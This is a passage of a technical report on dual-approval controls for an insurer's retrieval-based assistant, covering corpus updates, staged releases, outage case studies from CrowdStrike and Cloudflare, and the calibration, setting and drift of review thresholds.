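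The comparison should use the text the assistant will receive. If software misreads a table while converting a PDF, both approvers will see a correct PDF, but the assistant will get the wrong figure.

The second approver checks answers because a new document can change how the assistant responds to questions on other subjects. The ordinary system that Huwiler and colleagues tested retrieved five passages per question. If a new brochure contains five passages that resemble a question about empty homes, such a system may retrieve those instead of the clause that answers it. An expert reading the brochure could miss this problem because the brochure itself may contain no mistakes.

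| Step | What it can catch | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | Text with no owner, source or dates | False text on a complete form |
| Comparison | Changed figures, missing lines, changed access rights | Errors already in the live version |
| Test questions | Old passages still in use, crowded-out passages, bad splits | Topics without a question, wrong expected answers |
| Subject expert | False or misleading content | Effects on other topics |
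| Second approver | Unexpected changes in answers, some contradictions | Effects that the test questions don't reveal |
| Small share of traffic | Problems that only real questions bring out | Wrong answers that look normal |

An error in the signed source will pass both approvers, because the expert checks the text against that source and the expected test answers come from it. If the lawyers themselves wrote $50, the insurer may owe its customers the lower excess, and no control over the corpus can fix that. Both approvers can also miss a contradiction with an old leaflet that neither knows about and no test question covers.

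### An excess of $500 becomes $50

Suppose the insurer replaces its home policy document with a new edition, and the conversion software drops a zero from the standard excess. Each day, 160 staff look-ups and 40 customer replies depend on that figure. If each wrong look-up costs $5 and each wrong reply costs $400, the mistake would cost $16,800 a day.

The comparison finds 340 changed sentences, mostly new numbering and formatting. An expert who reads them in order could easily overlook one missing digit. Ouyang and colleagues faced a similar problem with successive versions of Wikipedia articles. They used a program to find changed sentences, then trained a small model to separate changes of fact from changes of wording. The model was right 96.8 per cent of the time. At that rate it would misclassify about 11 of the insurer's 340 changes, so the insurer should use such a model to sort the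 list without hiding any of it. A simpler rule could put every changed amount, date and time limit at the top. If there are 12 of these, the expert can check each against the signed policy in a few minutes.

Suppose she still misses the error, perhaps because $50 is the correct excess for broken windows. The program then runs 300 test questions. The live version gives the standard excess as $500, and the new one gives it as $50. The author didn't list this answer among those that should change, so the second approver has a clear reason to stop publication.

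She might miss the one wrong answer if the software reported only a total score, since 299 right out of 300 is 99.7 per cent. Badagi and colleagues recommend mandatory gates for this, which are requirements an answer must meet however well it scores otherwise. The insurer could require every test answer that states an amount of money to be correct.

They also recommend repeating each question, because a model's answer can vary between runs. If an old copy of the policy remains in the corpus and causes a wrong answer in 30 per cent of runs, a single run would miss the problem 70 per cent of the time, five runs 17 per cent, and ten runs 3 per cent.

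The test misses the error if nobody wrote a question about the excess, or if the author took the expected answers from the faulty text. Each changed amount should therefore have its own question, and someone other than the author should take the expected answer from the signed policy. Changing an expected answer should also need two approvals, because otherwise the author could make a failing test pass.

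If the error gets past both approvers, the staged release is the last chance to catch it before it reaches everyone. The insurer might start with 5 per cent of staff look-ups, where errors do the least harm. The error would then produce eight wrong answers a day, which would cost $40. But over two days, an ordinary 2 per cent sample would have only an 18 per cent chance of catching any of the 16 wrong answers, even if the reviewers had the signed policy, so a small release with ordinary sampling would mostly delay the harm.

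A better method is to run the old version in the background on the same questions and list the answers whose amounts differ. All eight wrong answers would then appear on the first day's list. When the release reaches customers, the insurer should assign versions by customer rather than by message, so that nobody is told $500 in the morning and $50 in the afternoon.

During a staged release, everyone outside the small share still gets the old answer, even when the new text is right. If the new terms start on 1 January, the insurer should therefore begin the staged release in December and label the text as applying only from 1 January.

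If the insurer releases the error to everyone and discovers it two days later, it will have sent 400 wrong answers, at a cost of $33,600. After the rollback, the insurer must still write to the 80 customers who received a wrong reply, so it needs a record of which passages each reply used.

### CrowdStrike's content update

CrowdStrike released new versions of its Windows security software to customers in stages, but it didn't stage the content files that help the software recognise attacks. On 19 July 2024 it released a faulty content file that sent more than 8 million Windows systems into reboot loops, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage*.

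CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains how the file passed its checks. The definition for this type of content listed 21 inputs, but the program on customers' computers supplied only 20. Earlier files accepted any value for the 21st input, so the program never had to read it. The new file required a particular value, so the program tried to read an input that didn't exist, and Windows crashed.

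The automatic validator missed this because it was also written for 21 inputs. Automated testing during development used 12 fixed cases, all of which accepted any value in the last position. Four earlier releases had worked, but none had used the faulty part. CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) gives those successes as one reason for releasing the new file. A test set with no question about the excess would have the same gap. A second approver who relied on the validator's result would have approved CrowdStrike's file too.

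CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but that didn't restart the crashed computers, and some needed manual repair. It took until 29 July for about 99 per cent of the affected type of installation to be online again. If CrowdStrike had sent the file to 1 per cent of computers first and then waited, the same error might have crashed about 80,000. The company now releases updates in stages, waits between stages, and rolls back if problems appear.

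This is strong evidence for staging changes whose failures are obvious. A crashed computer stops reporting to CrowdStrike, but an assistant that quotes the wrong excess keeps running normally, so staging would help the insurer less unless the insurer also compared the answers.

### Feeds that update every hour

Suppose the insurer's corpus includes a list of approved repairers that updates every hour. Two people can approve the source, the format and the limits within which updates may pass automatically, since they can't sensibly approve 24 versions a day. A program could then reject an update if the number of repairers changed by more than 10 per cent, a phone number had the wrong length, or an excess changed at all.

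Cloudflare, whose network delivers and protects websites, had a major outage because of an automatic feed. According to Cloudflare (2025), a database query rebuilt a file for detecting bots every five minutes and sent it across the whole network. On 18 November 2025, a change to database permissions made the query return duplicate rows. The duplicates increased the file from its usual 60 or so entries to more than the limit of 200, and the software that read it failed.

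Only part of the database had the new permissions at first, so good and bad files alternated and the network repeatedly recovered and failed again. This led engineers to suspect an attack. They stopped the feed and restored an earlier file, and most traffic recovered about three hours after the trouble began. A size check before distribution would have helped, but requiring two approvals for file changes would not have, because nobody had proposed a change to the file itself.

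In 2026 Cloudflare reported that when its systems can't read a new configuration, they now keep the last good one where possible. The insurer could do the same, with a time limit. A list of repairers from three hours ago is probably fine, but after a day or so the assistant should stop quoting it and pass the question to a person.

### Imports too large to read

If the insurer buys a competitor and inherits 20,000 documents, two ten-minute approvals per document would take about 6,700 hours of staff time. Most of those documents will rarely be used to answer a question. The insurer can find the important ones by loading everything into a test copy and running last month's questions on it. If 400 documents supply 90 per cent of the passages retrieved, two approvals for each of them would take about 133 hours in total.

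For the other 19,600 documents, finding no faults in a random sample of 998 would rule out a fault rate of 0.5 per cent, assuming reviewers catch 60 per cent of faults. One person could read the sample in about 166 hours. Up to 98 faulty documents could still remain, so the insurer should publish the import in batches, grouped by source and file type. If the documents in one batch share a conversion error, a single rollback can remove the whole batch.

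In a large import, each document's dates and scope matter as much as its text. In the system that Wang and colleagues describe, software extracts each document's issuer, dates and area of application, and people review the result. The assistant excludes documents that don't apply before it ranks the rest. With about 73,000 candidate documents, the system scored 97.7 on 200 questions, compared with 88.1 for a hosted service.

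Wang and colleagues were testing their own company's product, and the two systems also differed in their retrieval software and language model, so labels may explain only part of the gap. A wrong label can also exclude the right document, so their system filters by label only when confidence in the extracted label is high enough. This seems a sensible precaution for any import that people can't read in full.

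### Deletions and urgent corrections

When approvers review a deletion, they have no new text to read, so they need to know what the assistant will retrieve instead. If only irrelevant passages remain, it may well reply that it doesn't know. The models in *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* almost always did so when given irrelevant text. A similar but wrong passage is more dangerous. For example, if the insurer deletes the home policy's clause on empty homes, the assistant might answer from the policy for holiday lets.

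Deleting a limit or exclusion can also make the assistant less cautious. Without the clause on empty homes, "we cover burst pipes" has no exception, and a dishonest employee could delete the clause for that reason. An ordinary deletion should therefore go through the same steps as an addition, including the test questions.

Old text should stay in the corpus while it still applies to any customer. In the burst-pipe example, last year's wording no longer applied to anybody, but many renewals leave some customers on the old terms for months. The insurer should label the old edition with the policies it covers, then delete it when the last of those policies ends.

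People are tempted to skip the staged release when a correction is urgent. On 5 December 2025, Cloudflare was rolling out protection against a newly disclosed security flaw in stages when engineers noticed that an internal testing tool couldn't handle the change. They switched the tool off through a system that updates the whole network within seconds. They had never used that switch on a rule of this type, and doing so triggered an old software error (Cloudflare, 2025). The failure lasted roughly 25 minutes and affected customers who accounted for about 28 per cent of the company's web traffic.

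The urgent protection was following the gradual procedure, and a side change that looked harmless caused the outage. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025) concludes that near-instant changes are often useful but "rarely necessary". The insurer should test its emergency switches in advance on every type of content they may have to remove.

### Wrong content that stays live longer

One objection is that requiring two approvals also delays corrections when the live text is wrong. If a colleague notices the $50 excess on Monday morning and approval of the corrected document takes a day, the delay costs another $16,800.

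As a rough calculation, suppose 3 per cent of proposed changes contain a fault that would do $16,800 of harm a day for five days. The subject expert misses 40 per cent of these faults, and the second approver catches 30 per cent of those. The second approval prevents about $302 of harm per change on average. That is worth a day's delay for a routine update that would prevent $100 of harm a day, but clearly not for the correction to the excess.

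The insurer can avoid most of the loss with a fast path for removal. One person is allowed to make the assistant more cautious, so that person can block the topic at once, and the assistant would then send every question about the excess to a member of staff. If each answer took $5 of staff time, the 200 daily questions would cost $1,000, compared with $16,800 for leaving the error live. Blocking the whole topic is safer than deleting one passage, because a deletion could remove an exclusion or leave the assistant to answer from a similar passage.

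The fast path doesn't help when the corpus lacks something customers need, such as the terms of a new product, because there is no wrong text to remove. Not every correction should take a day, either. Restoring a missing zero changes only one figure, which two people with the signed policy could check in ten minutes. The correction would spend most of the day waiting for them to become free, so the insurer could put two approvers on duty for corrections and let the rest of the queue wait.

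## Dual control over threshold changes

A threshold change may consist only of replacing 0.30 with 0.40 in a settings file. The approver can't check it against a signed policy, as they could with a new document, so they have to judge the number by its effect on thousands of outputs.

### Four thresholds

An assistant like the insurer's uses at least four thresholds. Raising a threshold makes the assistant more cautious in some cases and less cautious in others.

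| Threshold | What it decides | Effect of raising the number |
|---|---|---|
| Risk score for review | Drafts at or above it wait for a person | Fewer drafts get a human check |
| Confidence needed to answer | Below it, the assistant declines to answer | Fewer answers, and usually fewer wrong ones |
| Similarity needed to retrieve | The search drops passages that score below it | Less irrelevant text, but more missing clauses |
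| Point of escalation | After this many failed answers, a member of staff takes over | Customers wait longer for a person |

Changing the similarity threshold is risky in either direction, since raising it can drop the clause on empty homes and lowering it can let in a clause from the policy for holiday lets.

### Scores and probabilities

It is natural to read a risk score of 0.30 as a 30 per cent chance of error. That reading is correct only if the score is *calibrated*, which means that about 30 per cent of the drafts scoring 0.30 really are wrong. The usual measure of miscalibration sorts outputs into bins by stated confidence and averages the gaps:

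*ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|*

Here *n_b* is the number of outputs in a bin and *n* is the total. For language models the gaps can be very large. Kotte (2026) tested six open models on eight datasets in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* and found that average confidence ranged from 74 to 97 per cent, while measured error ranged from 3 to 80 per cent.

Recalibration can correct scores fairly easily. In *IDRAAK* (2026), a test of software that detects changes of meaning in technical requirements, raw scores had an expected calibration error of up to 0.464. Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve from scores to observed outcomes, reduced it to below 0.02. But this normally keeps the scores in the same order, so it doesn't help a threshold separate correct answers from incorrect ones.

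Kotte also measured how well each score ranked outputs, as the chance that a correct output gets a better score than an incorrect one. Random scores would achieve 0.5. On seven of the eight datasets, the best score was how often a model's repeated answers agreed, which achieved 0.60 to 0.82. Two scores based on the model's word probabilities achieved only 0.49 to 0.62. With a score that poor, the insurer would gain little by moving the threshold, because the drafts on either side of it would be wrong about equally often.

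### From Chow's rule to conformal risk control

The theory of when a machine should decline to answer began with character recognition. Chow (1957) assigned separate weights to errors, rejections and correct recognitions, and looked for the system with the lowest overall risk. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) traces the cost-based model of rejection to Chow's later paper, from 1970. In the terms used here, the rule is to pass an output to a person when

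*p(x) × h > c*

where *p(x)* is the probability that this particular output is wrong. It is the insurer's cost rule for a single output and a perfect reviewer. With a sensitivity of 0.6, the cut-off in class B is an error probability of 0.83 per cent. If the insurer's risk score were calibrated, the right review threshold would therefore be about 0.008. A threshold of 0.30 can make sense only because the score is not a probability.

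Chow's rule is optimal only if the probabilities are exact, and *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) says they can't be known exactly in practice. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that estimation errors make the rule suboptimal and proposes separate thresholds for different classes of data.

The penalty for declining can also be hard to specify. One alternative is to cap the error rate among the answers given, called the *selective risk*, and then maximise *coverage*, the share of questions answered. Another is to limit how many outputs the system may decline. *Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate* (2019) recommends this limit when the bottleneck is how fast people can process the declined outputs. A manager applies the same kind of limit by sending reviewers the riskiest drafts they have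 time for. This keeps the review queue full, but on a day with many risky drafts, the riskiest draft left out may be as dangerous as the least risky one reviewed.

Classical thresholds generally can't guarantee an error rate without assumptions about how the data are distributed, according to *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (2026). *Conformal risk control* offers such a guarantee. In Kotte's version it works as follows:

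1. People label a random set of past outputs that nobody used to build the score.
2. For the strictest candidate threshold, a program finds the error rate among the outputs it would release, and calculates an upper confidence limit on that rate.
3. The program loosens the threshold step by step and stops at the first candidate whose limit exceeds the target.
4. The organisation uses the last threshold that passed.

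The simplest upper limit is

*R + √(ln(2/δ) / (2n))*

where *R* is the observed error rate, *n* the number of released outputs in the labelled set, and *δ* the accepted chance that the guarantee fails. For a target of 0.83 per cent and a *δ* of 5 per cent, the insurer would need about 26,600 labelled replies without a single error. The exact binomial limit used by Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, needs only 358. The choice of formula matters enormously when errors are rare.

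No formula can make up for a weak assistant. If a share *μ* of all outputs is wrong and the target for released outputs is *α*, Kotte shows that the system must hold back at least

*(μ − α) / (1 − α)*

To cut class B's error rate from 2 to 0.5 per cent, the insurer must hold back at least 1.5 per cent of replies, or 30 a day. That minimum is enough only if the score ranks nearly every error ahead of the correct replies.

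### What the guarantee assumes

The guarantee depends on the labelled and future outputs being random draws from the same population, and Kotte states that a shift in that population voids it. In 14 of 16 tests where Kotte chose a threshold on one dataset and applied it to a harder one, the error rate among released outputs exceeded the target.

Salem and colleagues found that much milder changes can push errors over a set limit. They set an error limit of 10 per cent on multiple-choice science questions. When hard questions rose from a third to half of the total, the error rate under a single threshold exceeded the limit in 47 per cent of trials with one model and 32 per cent with another. Separate thresholds for easy, medium and hard questions removed these violations in both models. But a single threshold that let the model answer the same share of questions as the full method protected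 each group about equally well, so most of the benefit came from answering fewer questions.

Even without a shift, the single threshold exceeded its limit in 9 to 11 per cent of trials, although the design allowed only 5 per cent. Salem and colleagues attribute this to small calibration sets. Another likely cause is that they chose the loosest acceptable threshold out of 100 without Kotte's rule of stopping at the first failure.

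New instructions can also break the guarantee. When Salem and colleagues told a model to reason step by step and kept the old threshold, the error rate rose from 7.3 to 20.3 per cent. Recalibrating the threshold reduced it to 6.7 per cent, but coverage was 36 per cent instead of 67. More formal wording hardly changed anything. The insurer should therefore test its thresholds after every change to the standing instructions, even if nobody has changed the thresholds themselves.

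The labels also have to be correct. When Salem and colleagues flipped 5 per cent of their labels at random, their method became more cautious. The insurer's reviewers miss errors, so its labels would probably have the opposite effect and make every threshold look safer than it is. The labels should come from more careful readers than those who review the ordinary queue.

### Raising the review threshold from 0.30 to 0.40

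Suppose 1,200 of the 1,980 class B replies each day score at least 0.30 and go to a reviewer, and 420 of those score at least 0.40. The queue's manager proposes raising the threshold to 0.40. That would send out 780 more replies a day without review and save $1,560 a day.

If 2 per cent of those replies are wrong, they contain 15.6 errors, of which reviewers would have corrected 9.4. Losing those corrections costs $3,744, so the insurer is $2,184 a day worse off. If 0.5 per cent are wrong, the lost corrections cost $936 and the insurer gains $624 a day. The decision therefore depends on the error rate in the 0.30–0.40 band, which the averages the manager is likely to quote don't measure.

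| Risk score | Replies a day | Errors if 2% of the band is wrong | Errors if 0.5% of the band is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 or more | 420 | 21.7 | 33.4 |
| 0.30 to 0.40 | 780 | 15.6 | 3.9 |
| Below 0.30 | 780 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| All class B | 1,980 | 39.6 | 39.6 |

In both cases the error rate is 2 per cent for the whole class and 3.1 per cent for the drafts in the queue, so somebody has to look at the band itself.

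This takes little extra work before a loosening, because reviewers already read every draft in the band. The insurer would give up their corrections, so it can count them without estimating the error rate or the sensitivity. Reviewing the band pays for itself if it produces more than 3.9 real corrections a day, or 39 over ten days. The expected ten-day count is about 94 if 2 per cent of the drafts are wrong and 23 if 0.5 per cent are. If the count is 28 or fewer, the insurer can conclude with 95 per cent confidence that the reviews cost more than they save. There is an 85 per cent chance of a count that low if the true error rate is 0.5 per cent. An expert should confirm each correction, so that a reviewer's changes of style don't count.

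But the count might be low only because the reviewers are tired. If 2 per cent of the band is wrong and reviewers catch one error in five, they will make about three corrections a day, and the band will look safe to release. An expert with plenty of time should therefore also read 600 randomly chosen replies from the band. She would find about 12 errors at the higher rate and three at the lower. If she finds many that the reviewers missed, the insurer needs to improve its reviewing rather than loosen the threshold.

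### Who gains from a looser threshold

The manager who proposes the change stands to gain from it. Her staff would have 39 fewer hours of reading a day, and her backlog and costs would fall at once. The wrong replies would harm customers and make work for the complaints and claims departments, perhaps months later. Even if she is honest, she may give more weight to a saving she sees every day than to errors she rarely hears about.

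The insurer as a whole has a weaker form of the same incentive. Suppose, as before, that it bears only $100 of the $400 harm from a wrong reply. At a 2 per cent error rate, the lost corrections would cost the insurer $936 a day and its customers $2,808. The insurer would gain $624 a day from a change that leaves it and its customers together $2,184 worse off. The second approver should therefore come from outside the queue's budget, preferably from a department that deals with the consequences of errors, and the forecast she sees must include the harm to customers.

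The manager can avoid this scrutiny by changing the threshold in small steps. If the insurer required two approvals only for changes larger than 0.05, the manager could reach 0.40 alone in five steps of 0.02. Each step would release about 156 more replies a day. A band that narrow also produces only a fifth as many corrections, so collecting the same evidence would take about 50 days instead of ten. The insurer should measure every change from the last value that two people approved, and test the whole band between that value and the new one.

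### What the second approver receives

For the change to 0.40, the evidence might look like this:

| Item | Contents | Reason to refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Band sample | Ten days of confirmed corrections and the expert's 600 readings | More than 28 corrections, or a sample that the queue's manager picked |
| Forecast | Errors, harm and review hours at several possible error rates | Only one estimate, or no figure for harm to customers |
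| Results by customer group | The same figures for each group | A group in which review still pays |
| Expiry date | Return to 0.30 after 90 days unless two people renew the change | No date |
| Condition for reversal | Six or more errors in the first ten days' sample of released replies | Nobody assigned to read the sample |

Separating the results by customer group can change the decision. Suppose 0.5 per cent of the 780 replies in the band are wrong on average, but 80 of the replies go to customers who write in Spanish, and these contain 2.5 of the 3.9 errors. Releasing the other 700 replies would gain $1,064 a day, while releasing the 80 Spanish-language customers' replies would lose $440 a day. The insurer should keep the threshold at 0.30 for customers who write in Spanish and raise it for the rest.

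To show that a group is below break-even at a sensitivity of 0.6, reviewers must check 598 replies and find no errors. That takes about eight days for a group with 80 replies a day but four months for a group with five, so it is safer to keep reviewing the smaller group.

Once the threshold rises, nobody reads the replies in that band any more, so the corrections stop. The insurer therefore has to sample what it releases. If reviewers read one in ten of the newly released replies, they will read 780 in ten days. This costs $1,560, which is one day's saving. If 2 per cent of the replies are wrong, reviewers have a 90 per cent chance of finding six or more errors, enough to trigger the reversal. There is about a 3 per cent chance of a needless reversal if only 0.5 per cent are wrong.

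Reversing the change also requires enough reviewers. The 39 hours are the daily work of five or six reviewers, and if the manager has moved them to other jobs, a return to 0.30 will give those who remain more work than they can handle. The forecast should therefore include where the reviewers will go and how quickly they can come back.

### An update that moves the scores

Suppose the supplier updates the model behind the risk score without announcing it, and every draft now scores 0.10 lower. A draft that used to score 0.35 now scores 0.25. The threshold is still 0.30, but the same 780 replies go out unread as if somebody had raised it to 0.40, and nobody had a change to approve because the update was unannounced.

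Shifts of this kind can be large. In *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*, Guo (2026) had AI models rate machine-learning conference submissions from 1 to 4 and counted 3 or 4 as an acceptance. The share of papers accepted fell by 52 percentage points between two versions of Claude Opus, on 183 randomly chosen papers, and by 53 points between two Gemini models, on 60 papers. No paper moved from rejection to acceptance. Telling the two Opus versions that about 30 per cent of papers are accepted did not remove the difference.

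On another 57 papers, the two Opus versions' rankings had a correlation of 0.73, although their acceptance shares differed by 44 percentage points. The versions ranked the papers in a broadly similar order, but far fewer papers passed the same cut-off with one version than with the other.

An organisation can't predict the direction of a shift and correct for it in advance. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) examined five version changes in essay scoring and found that severity moved by different amounts and in different directions, even within one family of models. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, compared old and new versions of three open models that scored research proposals. They separate three kinds of change because each needs a different remedy:

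| What changes | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Origin: scores move up or down and keep their order | A new Qwen version scored proposals about 0.3 standard deviations higher | Recalibrate |
| Order: some outputs change places | No new cut-off can restore the old order | Score the outputs again |
| Resolution: scores bunch together | A new Mistral version gave 93 per cent of proposals the same score | Don't use the new scorer |

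Zhang and Yang propose running about 200 test scorings before a new version scores anything important. If every score falls by 0.10, the insurer can lower the threshold to 0.20 and send the same drafts to review as before. If the scores rank the drafts in a different order, the old evidence about the band no longer applies and people must label a new sample. If most drafts get the same score, the insurer should review all of class B until it has a working score.

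A simple statistic can reveal such a change. *RADE* (2026) defines behavioural drift as the probability that a request gets a different outcome from the new version than from the old:

*D = Pr[g_old(x) ≠ g_new(x)]*

Here *g* is the outcome type, such as "send" or "hold for review". In the insurer's example, *D* is 780 out of 1,980, or 39 per cent. *D* doesn't detect a change in a reply's content if the reply still takes the same route, so the insurer must also check whether the answers are correct. The insurer can use its fixed test questions for both checks, and *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) recommends re-running such a set even when only the numerical precision changes.

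*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) cites a finding that as few as 50 labelled examples can recover most of the lost calibration. So few are unlikely to help much in class B, where 50 replies contain one error on average. The insurer also has to sample at random after an update, rather than check only the answers that look doubtful, because *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) found no single signal that reliably predicts which answers get worse.

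If the insurer can choose when to adopt a model update, two people should approve it, as they would a threshold change. Badagi and colleagues advise testing a new model with the existing instructions before changing them. The same order makes sense for thresholds, because if the model and the threshold change on the same day, nobody can tell which change let the extra errors through.

### Automatic tuning and reclassification

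Some organisations may want a program to adjust the threshold continuously. Kotte tested a method that moves it slightly after each outcome. When the data drifted gradually, the fixed threshold exceeded its error target in 15 of 25 cases, and the adjusted threshold did so in 1. When the new dataset was much harder than the old, both exceeded it in 14 of 16 tests. A monitor that was given the true outcome of every output, including those it held back, exceeded the target in none of the tests.

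The insurer's program would get much less information than that monitor, because people label only the drafts in the queue, and the insurer rarely hears about errors in the others. Worse, when reviewers tire and correct fewer drafts, the program might loosen the threshold as if the drafts had improved. A program that aims to keep the queue at 1,200 drafts would raise the threshold on the day of a storm, when many more replies are risky.

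Automatic tuning can still be useful within limits. Two people should approve the tuning program's target, the data it uses and the range within which it may move the threshold, perhaps from 0.25 to 0.32. The data must include a random sample of released replies. If the threshold reaches either end of the range, the program should stop and alert both approvers.

An employee can also remove replies from review without changing a threshold. For example, if she moves 300 daily replies about renewals from class B to class A, where nobody reviews outputs before release, those that scored 0.30 or more are no longer reviewed. Extending the list of exempt standard texts or changing the score formula can have the same effect.

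The insurer should therefore define a loosening by its effect on which outputs are reviewed. Before any change to the settings goes live, a program can run last month's outputs through the old and new versions and list those that would lose their review. If the list contains any outputs, the change needs two approvals, even if an equal number of other outputs would gain a review.

### Whether tightening needs two approvals

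The fast path for corrections lets one person make the assistant more cautious. There is a good case for letting one person tighten thresholds the same way, since a mistaken tightening produces a queue that everyone can see.

But a stricter threshold can let more errors through. Suppose nine reviewers can read 1,260 drafts a day at three minutes each, and one person lowers the threshold so that the queue grows from 1,200 drafts to 1,600. The extra 400 contain about one error. If the reviewers try to finish the queue, they have less than two and a half minutes per draft, and if their sensitivity falls from 0.6 to below 0.58, they will catch fewer errors than before. If they keep to their normal pace, another 340 customers will be waiting at the end of each day.

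It still seems right to let one person tighten a threshold immediately, because waiting for a colleague during a real fault could cost thousands of dollars. Two people should then use a workload forecast to decide, by the end of the next working day, whether to keep the stricter value. Until they decide, the stricter value should stay in place and reviewers should start with the highest scores. If a suspected fault prompted the tightening, a return to 0.30 should need both people's approval, because the evidence behind the earlier approval may no longer hold.

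Some changes that look like tightening should need two approvals from the start. Lowering the review threshold for one group of customers makes those customers wait longer for replies, which could be unfair or even malicious. Raising or lowering the similarity threshold also requires two approvals, along with the fixed test questions used for a new document. If bad retrieval is causing dangerous answers, one person can block the affected topic while the two approvers find a better threshold.
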